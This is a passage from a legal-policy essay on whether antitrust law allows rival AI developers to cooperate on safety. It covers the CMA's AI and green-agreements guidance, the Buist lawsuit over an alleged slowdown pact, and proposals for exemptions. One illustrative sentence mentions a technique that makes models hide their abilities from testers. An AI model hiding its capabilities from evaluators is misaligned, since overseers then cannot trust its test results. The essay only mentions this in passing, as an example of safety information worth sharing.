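The CMA's statement is probably the most favorable one that any of these enforcers made about rival developers' safety work in 2023 or 2024, since Khan and Kanter gave no widely reported reaction to the Forum. It applies most clearly to sharing information about dangers and to the Forum's joint research. Companies can't infer much from it about a slowdown agreement, because nothing the CMA had just described involved a promise to delay a model.

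Earlier in the same chapter, the CMA warned all companies that cooperate with competitors on foundation models to make sure that "the terms of their cooperation comply with UK competition law". It gave collaboration on new products as an example but didn't say which terms would comply.

The CMA also reminded companies that a member of a cartel can report it in return for immunity or a smaller penalty. That would make a secret slowdown agreement risky for everyone in it. If companies A, B and C agreed to wait six months and A's lawyers became worried, A could report the other two and perhaps pay no fine, as Daimler did in the diesel case.

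In the chapter, the CMA listed four safety concerns: misuse, misinformation, bias, and misalignment, in which a model acts against its designers' intentions or human values. It then wrote that safety regulation might be needed where markets don't produce the best outcome, for example because "competition has not resulted in sufficient investment into AI safety".

The CMA said that competition might produce too little safety, which is the main premise of the case for slowing down. After *Professional Engineers*, American judges may not accept that argument as a defense. The CMA proposed regulation as the remedy and didn't suggest that developers fix the problem by agreement. It also warned that overly burdensome rules could become "a significant barrier to entry", three years before Ferguson made the same point at Georgetown.

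### Cardell in Washington

By April 2024 the CMA was more worried about competition. Sarah Cardell, its chief executive, spoke in Washington on April 11, the day before Khan's remark about collusion at the same conference. In her *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair's Showcase*, she said the CMA had been "curious" when it started its review and now had "real concerns". The CMA had found more than 90 partnerships and investments linking Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia to other companies in the industry. Cardell said enforcers should "almost certainly" have acted faster against the large digital platforms, and she didn't want to repeat the mistake with AI.

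Safety came up only in her last answer. She said it was outside the CMA's "direct remit" but connected to its work, and gave two examples.

One of the CMA's points was that having many different models, with safeguards, helps limit the damage when something goes wrong. If every bank and hospital runs on the same model, a single flaw can hurt all of them at once. This is a good argument about flaws that spread because everyone depends on one supplier, but it works less well for a model that is dangerous on its own. The more companies that can build such a model, the more likely it is that one of them will be careless.

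Cardell's other example was common standards. She called it "extremely positive" that AI safety standards and rules were developing around the world. But the largest companies were heavily involved in writing them, and she wanted to be sure that the result "does not act as a blocker for innovators and challengers". The CMA would therefore look at who wrote the release standard shared by A, B and C, and whether D could afford to meet it. Cardell didn't mention joint testing, warnings between developers, or an agreement to slow down.

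### The papers of April 2024

The CMA published a short paper on the day of the speech and a longer technical report five days later. In the short paper, *AI Foundation Models* (2024), it said it wanted "sharp-edged competition" both from independent developers and between the largest established companies. A slowdown agreement would deliberately reduce competition between the largest companies.

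The CMA also said it would be more concerned about a partnership if one partner gained influence over how the other develops its models, particularly if the two exchange information and their incentives could become aligned. The CMA had investments such as Microsoft's in OpenAI in mind, but the description partly fits joint testing, since B learns about A's unreleased model and may persuade A to change it. The precautions in the American guidelines of 2000, such as keeping marketing staff out of a joint project, would reduce the concern.

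The CMA wrote that healthy competition can give companies a reason to innovate on "safety, accuracy and reliability". In 2023 it had stressed that competition might lead companies to underinvest in safety. Both can be true, since customers are more willing to pay for accuracy than for the safety of strangers. But the change in emphasis suggests that the CMA had become more interested in protecting competition than in discussing where it fails.

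The CMA's *AI Foundation Models technical update report* (2024) discusses accountability at greater length. When the CMA asked developers how they were protecting consumers, some mentioned the Frontier Model Forum and their work on industry safety standards. The CMA recorded this without comment. It asked each company to take responsibility for "what they control" and to tell the businesses that build on its models about the models' risks. So the CMA wants suppliers to share information about dangers with their customers. It didn't address whether a developer may give a competitor the same warning in private.

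One contributor to the review said that standardized benchmarks are necessary for effective competition because customers need them to compare models. But they are expensive to build, and a company may have little reason to share one, so the contributor suggested that government and independent third parties could help. The CMA reported this idea but didn't endorse it. If the contributor is right, A, B and C might persuade a competition enforcer to accept a shared safety test by arguing that it lets customers choose the safer model, provided each company remains free to do better than the others.

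The 2024 papers and the joint statement Cardell signed that July do not discuss any agreement among developers about the pace of their work.

### What rivals may do for the environment

The CMA has been much more specific about environmental cooperation than about AI safety. On October 12, 2023, less than a month after its first AI report, it published guidance for competitors that want to work together on environmental problems. In its *Consultation Document sustainability guidance*, the CMA worried that fear of competition law was causing companies to be "unnecessarily or mistakenly deterred" from lawful cooperation, a complaint that AI developers also make.

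*Green agreements guidance*, the CMA's summary of the document, lists types of agreement that are unlikely to be a problem. Competitors may run joint awareness campaigns, set non-binding targets for their industry and help one another monitor progress. They may also carry out projects that none of them could manage alone, adopt a common standard or phase out unsustainable products. An agreement that covers less than 10 percent of the market is usually safe too, as long as it isn't a disguised way to fix prices or share out customers.

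An agreement that is likely to raise prices or reduce choice, quality or output needs closer examination, and one that limits "quality or innovation" is very likely to be unlawful. A restrictive agreement can still be exempt if it meets the four conditions that British law shares with EU law.

The CMA went further than the European Commission on the requirement that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. For most environmental agreements, the benefits must compensate the people who buy the affected product. For agreements that fight climate change, the CMA counts benefits to all UK consumers, as the law firm HSF Kramer's *CMA publishes Green Agreements Guidance* (2023) explains.

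That difference could decide whether a delay in AI qualifies. In the European example, a delay that cost customers €100 million failed this condition because only €50 million of its €1 billion expected benefit reached them. Under the climate rule, the same delay would pass if the whole benefit went to UK consumers, because all of it would count.

### Whether AI safety would qualify

The CMA's generous treatment of climate agreements doesn't cover AI. According to the law firm Freshfields, the CMA left broader social objectives out of its final guidance, and agreements that pursue them can't use its open-door policy for advice and aren't protected from enforcement. Developers can still claim the ordinary exemption in the Competition Act, but to get the more generous treatment they would have to argue that AI agreements are analogous to climate agreements.

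Foot Anstey's *New CMA guidance on green agreements*, another law firm's account, gives the CMA's reasons for treating climate change differently: the size of the risk, the public's concern about it, and the UK's binding commitments to deal with it. The economics consultancy Oxera, in *Green agreements*, quotes the CMA on the "exceptional nature of the harms posed by climate change". AI developers could make a serious case on the size of the risk, and many people are worried about AI, but developers would struggle with the third reason. A company that cuts greenhouse gas emissions is helping to meet a target that Parliament has written into law, whereas no British law sets a comparable target for the pace of AI.

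Even as an analogy, the guidance is useful, because its list covers activities much like three of the four kinds of safety cooperation.

When A warns B and C about a flaw, or the three agree on a common form for reporting incidents, their cooperation is similar to companies helping one another monitor environmental targets.

Joint testing resembles a project that no company could carry out alone, because a company can't examine its own model as an outsider would. The CMA might reply that the company could hire an independent evaluator. The company would then need to explain what a competitor's engineers could find that the evaluator couldn't, such as a weakness they have already seen in their own models.

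A common safety standard fits the list well if it is open to D and leaves every developer free to exceed it. The reference to phasing out products even suggests that rivals may sometimes agree to stop selling something. But customers can usually buy a better replacement for a phased-out product, whereas a strict release standard makes them wait for the better product.

A slowdown agreement looks most like a limit on innovation, which the CMA put in the same list as price fixing. The developers' best hope of defending one would be a passage, highlighted by the law firm Travers Smith, in which the CMA accepts that an agreement might eliminate all competition "for a limited time" if this leads to a more sustainable and competitive market later. That reasoning could cover a six-month delay with a fixed end, if the developers had evidence that the market would be more competitive afterwards, but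 not an open-ended limit on the rate of progress.

The guidance also lets a group with an environmental plan ask the CMA for informal advice before starting, an option AI developers lack. The Fairtrade Foundation was the first to do so, with a plan for British retailers to commit to buying certain Fairtrade products for longer periods. WWF-UK followed with a climate agreement. According to Mondaq's *CMA publishes informal guidance on WWF UK climate change agreement*, the CMA won't take enforcement action over an agreement if it raised no concerns during these discussions.

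AI companies could also seek free informal advice from a more general service for innovators, a hub that the CMA and three other regulators ran from April 2024. It took applications until April 2025, according to JD Supra's *The UK's CMA and AI Foundation Models* (2024). The hub was meant for companies launching new products, so a group of rivals planning to delay theirs would have been an unusual applicant.

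### A new chair and instructions to support growth

In January 2025 the British government replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business, at first on an interim basis. Ministers wanted regulators to do more for economic growth. In May they issued a new "strategic steer", which sets the government's priorities for the CMA but does not decide its cases. It asked the CMA to support growth and investment and, when a problem arose in a global market, to consider whether enforcers in other countries were already dealing with it.

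Cardell had started to talk more about growth before Bokkerink left, and in 2025 she promised businesses faster and more predictable decisions. In March that year the CMA ended its long examination of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, after concluding that Microsoft didn't have enough control over OpenAI for the merger rules to apply. Because that decision was about a legal threshold, it is only weak evidence that the CMA's attitude had softened.

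The change is clearer in the CMA's descriptions of its own work. In April 2024 it promised another update on foundation models that autumn, but the timetable on its page for the review ends with the technical report of April 16. The CMA now says there that it is continuing to monitor AI markets, with a focus that includes "investment, productivity and growth", and that it may publish further updates from time to time.

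The government's instructions probably help some kinds of safety cooperation and hinder others. A CMA that wants to be predictable and to avoid discouraging investment has little reason to take action against safety staff who warn one another about flaws, and some reason to publish guidance that reassures them. But an agreement to develop AI more slowly is hard to defend to an agency that the government has told to promote growth. If the CMA also leaves global markets to other enforcers where it can, British policy on such an agreement may depend heavily on what US and EU authorities do first.

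### After the September 2026 calls for a slowdown

The first formal British step after Amodei's request came from Parliament. *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow* (Koopman, 2026) reported on September 22 that Parliament had called OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to an urgent hearing on AI safety. A parliamentary committee can question the companies and recommend a change in the law, but it can't tell them that an agreement is lawful.

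By early December, neither the CMA nor any British minister was widely known to have answered the calls for a slowdown. The CMA was paying attention to AI, however. On November 16, it and the other digital regulators sent ministers a joint letter about the responsible development of personal AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. When Meta launched such an agent, Muse, in the UK on November 24, the CMA (2026) issued a statement the same day reminding companies that consumer law applies to AI products and that they must not mislead customers about them.

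## How much the remarks count for companies and courts

On September 18, 2026, three days after Ferguson's remarks at Georgetown, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They claim that the four developers illegally agreed to slow down. The plaintiffs did not need an enforcer's permission to sue, and their claim does not depend on what an enforcer thinks of AI safety.

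### Buist v. Anthropic

The case is in the federal court for the Northern District of California. According to ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs subscribe to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers to those services nationwide. Levine (2026) explains in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that the plaintiffs make a single claim, under section 1 of the Sherman Act. They argue that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly are agreeing to restrain output and quality. They want triple damages and an injunction, which is a court order to stop.

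Plaintiffs in cartel cases usually have to uncover a secret deal. The plaintiffs in the AI slowdown lawsuit say this deal was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). In their account, Amodei's essay of September 12 was the proposal. Musk shared it within about an hour with the comment "Dario is right." Sam Altman wrote that he agreed and committed OpenAI to the first step of the plan. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the essay the right path forward and connected it to an industry-wide standards body he had proposed two months earlier. On September 14, Altman said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be."

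The plaintiffs also point to contacts that began before the essay. In July, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs say a working group of company representatives has met regularly since then. On September 15, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

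Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that OpenAI did not "need to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin. The plaintiffs answer that no waiver exists, that Congress has passed no exemption and that no agency ordered the companies to coordinate. According to Stan, they cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

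Asking in public whether a plan is lawful can later count against a company. The plaintiffs accept that companies may ask Congress, the White House or an agency to develop AI regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). That fits the immunity for joint lobbying that the Supreme Court discussed in *Allied Tube*. But the plaintiffs are suing over an alleged agreement among the companies, and they use Amodei's request only as evidence of that agreement.

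### The weak points

Section 1 requires an agreement, and it isn't clear that the executives agreed to anything. Musk's three words express an opinion. Altman committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan, which was to let in outside evaluators. OpenAI can do that alone, and it doesn't by itself slow anything. None of the quoted statements gives a date, a maximum rate of progress or the name of a model that a company will hold back. A slowdown agreement would assure each company that the others will hold back. If companies A, B and C only say that the industry should slow down, C still doesn't know whether A will release a new model on Monday.

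Courts can infer an agreement without a signed contract, so the working group is probably better evidence than the posts. The group looks like joint research if its members discussed how to measure dangerous capabilities, but the plaintiffs may have a real case if they discussed how long each company would wait. The plaintiffs can't yet show which they discussed, because their complaint includes no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. If the judge lets the case go forward, the plaintiffs can demand such records, and that may worry the companies more than the complaint itself. The claim against SpaceXAI looks weakest, because the July statement and Lehane's remark both concerned the other three companies.

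The plaintiffs also have trouble showing that they lost money, because their subscriptions cost the same as before. They argue that a subscriber pays for access to the seller's best models and for steady improvement, so paying the same price for slower improvement is a "quality-adjusted overcharge."

Suppose A, B and C together have 20 million American subscribers who each pay $20 a month, and a jury decides that a six-month delay made the service worth 10% less. Each subscriber has lost $2 a month, which comes to $240 million in all over the six months, and tripling makes it $720 million. The 10% would be hard to establish, because the plaintiffs would have to prove how good the models would have been without the agreement, which the developers themselves could not have predicted with much confidence.

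The plaintiffs also concede that no effect on products had appeared when they sued, because the alleged agreement was only days old and a model takes months to develop. They argue that the agreement had already changed the companies' incentives to invest and to release models. That is a better argument for an injunction, which can prevent a threatened loss, than for damages, which compensate for a loss already suffered.

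The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and after *Professional Engineers* they hardly need to. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, seems to share the concerns. He told the Associated Press that AI "could kill us all" if "private self-serving agreements" among the most powerful companies control its safety.

The companies' answers were due on October 14 and 15, and the first case conference is set for December 23 before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins. Levine reported in early October that the court had not certified a class, so the four plaintiffs could not yet sue on behalf of other subscribers. The court does not appear to have issued a ruling between then and early December.

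### What an enforcer's goodwill is worth

The Clayton Act lets people sue for three times what an antitrust violation cost them, without having to show that the FTC or the Justice Department agrees with them. The four subscribers could therefore have filed the same complaint that Friday even if Ferguson had praised Amodei's plan at Georgetown.

An enforcer's goodwill is still valuable. Only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges under the Sherman Act, and executives can go to prison for the worst violations, such as price fixing. A credible assurance from the Department would therefore remove the risk that probably frightens executives most. It would also spare the company a government investigation, in which officials can demand internal messages before filing a case.

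Officials' warnings influence companies more than their reassurance does. A warning about a plan tells companies that a powerful opponent may sue. Approval removes one possible plaintiff, but the state attorneys general and millions of customers could still sue. A cautious company would therefore react more strongly to Ferguson's "alarm bells" than it would have to praise, even though neither changes the law.

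### Has fear of antitrust law stopped safety work?

People who want officials to say more usually argue that legal uncertainty deters companies from useful cooperation. Felstead argues this in his 2025 legal study and his March 2026 Lawfare article. In the article, he writes that a company under commercial pressure may decide that the possible cost of a government case outweighs the benefits of working together, even if it would probably win. He cites a similar worry that the agencies expressed in their 2000 Collaboration Guidelines, but they were only giving an opinion about business in general.

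Better evidence would be a specific safety project that a company cancelled or scaled back because its lawyers advised it to. No leading AI developer appears to have publicly described one. The closest example is from 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. They used only models they had already released, and Felstead suggests this was "potentially" because they feared that regulators would object to tests of unreleased ones. He may be right, but the companies had other reasons too, since a developer has little desire to show a competitor its next product even when the law allows it.

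The companies' own requests are better documented. Anthropic asked for guidance in 2023 and has also said that "clarity on antitrust regulation" would help settle "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards." Abdullahi (2026) reported on September 14, in *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*, that OpenAI wanted Congress to clarify whether rivals who coordinated a slowdown might violate antitrust law. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption.

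Those two positions can be reconciled. Altman wanted to start at once on giving the public confidence in AI safety, which he mentioned alongside a federal framework of consistent safety requirements. OpenAI could begin that work while still unsure whether it could promise its competitors that it would slow down.

The companies' legal doubts were mostly about common standards and slowdown agreements, where doubt was reasonable. Their requests don't show that anyone gave up a project. Companies also have an incentive to exaggerate their doubts, since legal protection is useful to them even when they don't need it.

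A good deal of safety cooperation went ahead despite the uncertainty, which suggests that uncertainty was not a powerful deterrent. When the agencies withdrew the Collaboration Guidelines in December 2024, companies had less written guidance than at any time since 2000. The Frontier Model Forum still announced its information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models later that year. In 2026, Anthropic shared Mythos with some of its competitors through Project Glasswing. By Lehane's account, three of the leading developers then worked together for weeks without a waiver.

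This is fairly strong evidence that antitrust law has not stopped developers from sharing information or testing models together. It is weaker evidence that the law has had no effect, because the projects that became public are those that passed legal review, and there is little record of those that did not. If a company's lawyer rejects a plan to test a competitor's unreleased model, the advice is confidential and the competitor may never hear of the plan.

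There are documented cases of antitrust pressure ending cooperation in other industries, such as the closure of the advertising group GARM and the truck makers' retreat from their agreement with California. In both cases, officials had singled out the specific arrangement. No government official is known to have singled out the Frontier Model Forum, which may help explain why its members have kept cooperating.

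Antitrust law probably does deter AI companies from agreeing to slow down. They sought a broad exemption, according to Law360, which suggests that they did not want to try such an agreement without protection. Amodei's shift in November toward a law that would set speed limits also fits this explanation, although Ferguson's reaction could explain it equally well. But the Sherman Act is supposed to deter rivals from agreeing to limit output. Removing that deterrent here would require a change in the law, which clearer speeches from officials would not provide.

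The executives' July statement makes it harder to blame antitrust law. The signers said competitive pressure kept each of them from slowing down alone, even though the law already allows a company to do that.

### The case for leaving the law alone

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about agreements to slow the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption. The Chamber quotes them anonymously and gives no tally.

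The result is hard to interpret because some of the experts seem to have been considering milder forms of cooperation than a slowdown. One thought that a standard-setting body might deal with safety concerns within existing law. Another said that the rule of reason could handle "legitimate cooperation." Both may be right about a shared safety test and still think that a court would strike down a six-month delay. An expert who says existing law is good enough may also mean either that it allows a slowdown or that it is right to forbid one.

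Those who oppose any exemption make two main arguments. One contributor accepted that fear of the law may discourage some useful work but saw little reason to "clutter the law with bespoke exceptions." Another thought the major developers had already shown that safety does not drive their decisions, and so wanted the government to regulate AI in advance.

The strongest objection to this position is that someone has to regulate AI until Congress acts. Congress has not passed a law to pace AI, and Ferguson distrusts companies that ask for one. If the danger is as close as Amodei believes, telling developers to wait for legislation could mean that nobody slows down in time. People who think the danger is smaller or further off will find the objection much less troubling, so the disagreement is partly about the risks of AI, not just antitrust law.

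Hanley and Rao propose rules for safety talks that would apply "until real leadership arrives in Washington," which would allow some cooperation in the meantime. But private rules for a meeting can't stop a subscriber from suing over what the companies agreed there. Hanley and Rao also think the request for an exemption is a ruse. If it is, the companies behind it would also be in the safety talks, so someone independent would have to monitor them.

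Miller is more optimistic about existing law. The options that American law already offers companies vary widely in how much protection they give:

| Option | What it can cover | Protection against private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter or FTC advisory opinion | A specific project that the companies have not yet started | None |
| Notice to the government under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing, but not limits on output | A court applies the rule of reason and does not triple the damages |
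| The 2015 cybersecurity law, for as long as Congress keeps it in force | Exchanges of information about cyber threats | An exemption from antitrust law |
| An open standard-setting procedure | Common tests and technical standards | No immunity, but a better defense |
| Joint lobbying | Asking the government to impose a limit | Immunity for the lobbying, but not for a private agreement alongside it |

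The table also shows that the best objection to relying on existing routes is that they protect the kinds of cooperation that were already fairly safe. A, B and C could use them to exchange warnings or test one another's models, but none of the routes would protect a private promise to hold back a model.

### The case for guidance

Guidance appeals to people who think the law is roughly right but too hard to apply. Updated guidelines like those Felstead proposes, with explicit safe harbors for AI safety research, would help a lawyer who has to decide quickly whether engineers may join a call with a competitor.

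Companies can get a more specific answer about a planned project by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion. Neither reply binds a court or a private plaintiff.

Felstead considers this route more burdensome for companies than general guidance, but suggests the Justice Department could encourage AI developers to use it. One of the Chamber's contributors wanted answers that were "prompt (!)", since an approval is of little use if it arrives after two new generations of models. The procedure also covers only proposed conduct. If the working group described in *Buist* has met since July, its members can no longer ask for a review of those meetings, although they could ask about the next project.

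*Buist* shows the main weakness of guidance. Even if the FTC and the Justice Department had both published a statement in August approving talks about the pace of AI, the subscribers could still have sued in September. The statement might have persuaded a judge to look at the arrangement more carefully before condemning it, but the companies would have had to go through the lawsuit to find out. Guidance is therefore most useful where the law already favors the companies and they mainly need an agency to confirm it.

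How much the remarks count also depends on who is in office. One contributor to the Chamber's survey thought a business review letter would suit the issue well but wished for "more confidence that today's antitrust agencies would perform better."

### The case for a statutory safe harbor

Only Congress can protect companies from both private plaintiffs and the agencies, and Felstead describes two ways it could do so by building on existing statutes.

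One option is a narrow exemption for sharing information about dangerous models, copied from the 2015 cybersecurity law. This is the easier one to defend, because customers lose nothing if one company tells others that a certain technique makes models hide their abilities from testers. The main risk is that the companies will slip in other information, such as launch dates, but lawmakers could exclude that from the protection.

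Felstead's other, bolder proposal is to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to permit limits on output that are "demonstrably linked to risk mitigation." The protection would be triggered by specific discoveries, such as a new vulnerability or a dangerous capability newly emerged in a model. The process would have to be transparent, time-limited and open to review.

If such an amendment merely extended the Act's existing benefits to pauses, A, B and C would escape the per se rule and the tripling of damages, so in the earlier example they would owe at most $240 million instead of $720 million. But the pause could still easily fail under the rule of reason. To change that, Congress would have to say that pauses meeting the amendment's conditions are lawful, or tell judges to count the prevention of harm as a benefit.

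Opponents of an exemption can also ask who decides that a danger is real. Suppose A is behind its rivals. Its new model fails a test of whether it helps people make biological weapons, and under the agreement all three companies must pause for three months. B was about to release a better model that passes the same test. A now has three months to catch up, and the exemption protects the arrangement because A's test result was genuine. An independent reviewer could let B go ahead, but would need access to both models and enough expertise to disagree with the companies that built them.

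One of the Chamber's contributors warned of a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another expected that any single exemption Congress wrote would be incoherent. Felstead concedes that gridlock makes legislation difficult, though not impossible.

These are serious reasons to keep an exemption narrow, with an end date and an outside reviewer, but weaker reasons to prefer guidance for a slowdown agreement, because guidance can't authorize one. If lawmakers think such an agreement is too dangerous to permit, they can refuse the exemption and either set the pace themselves or leave it to the market.
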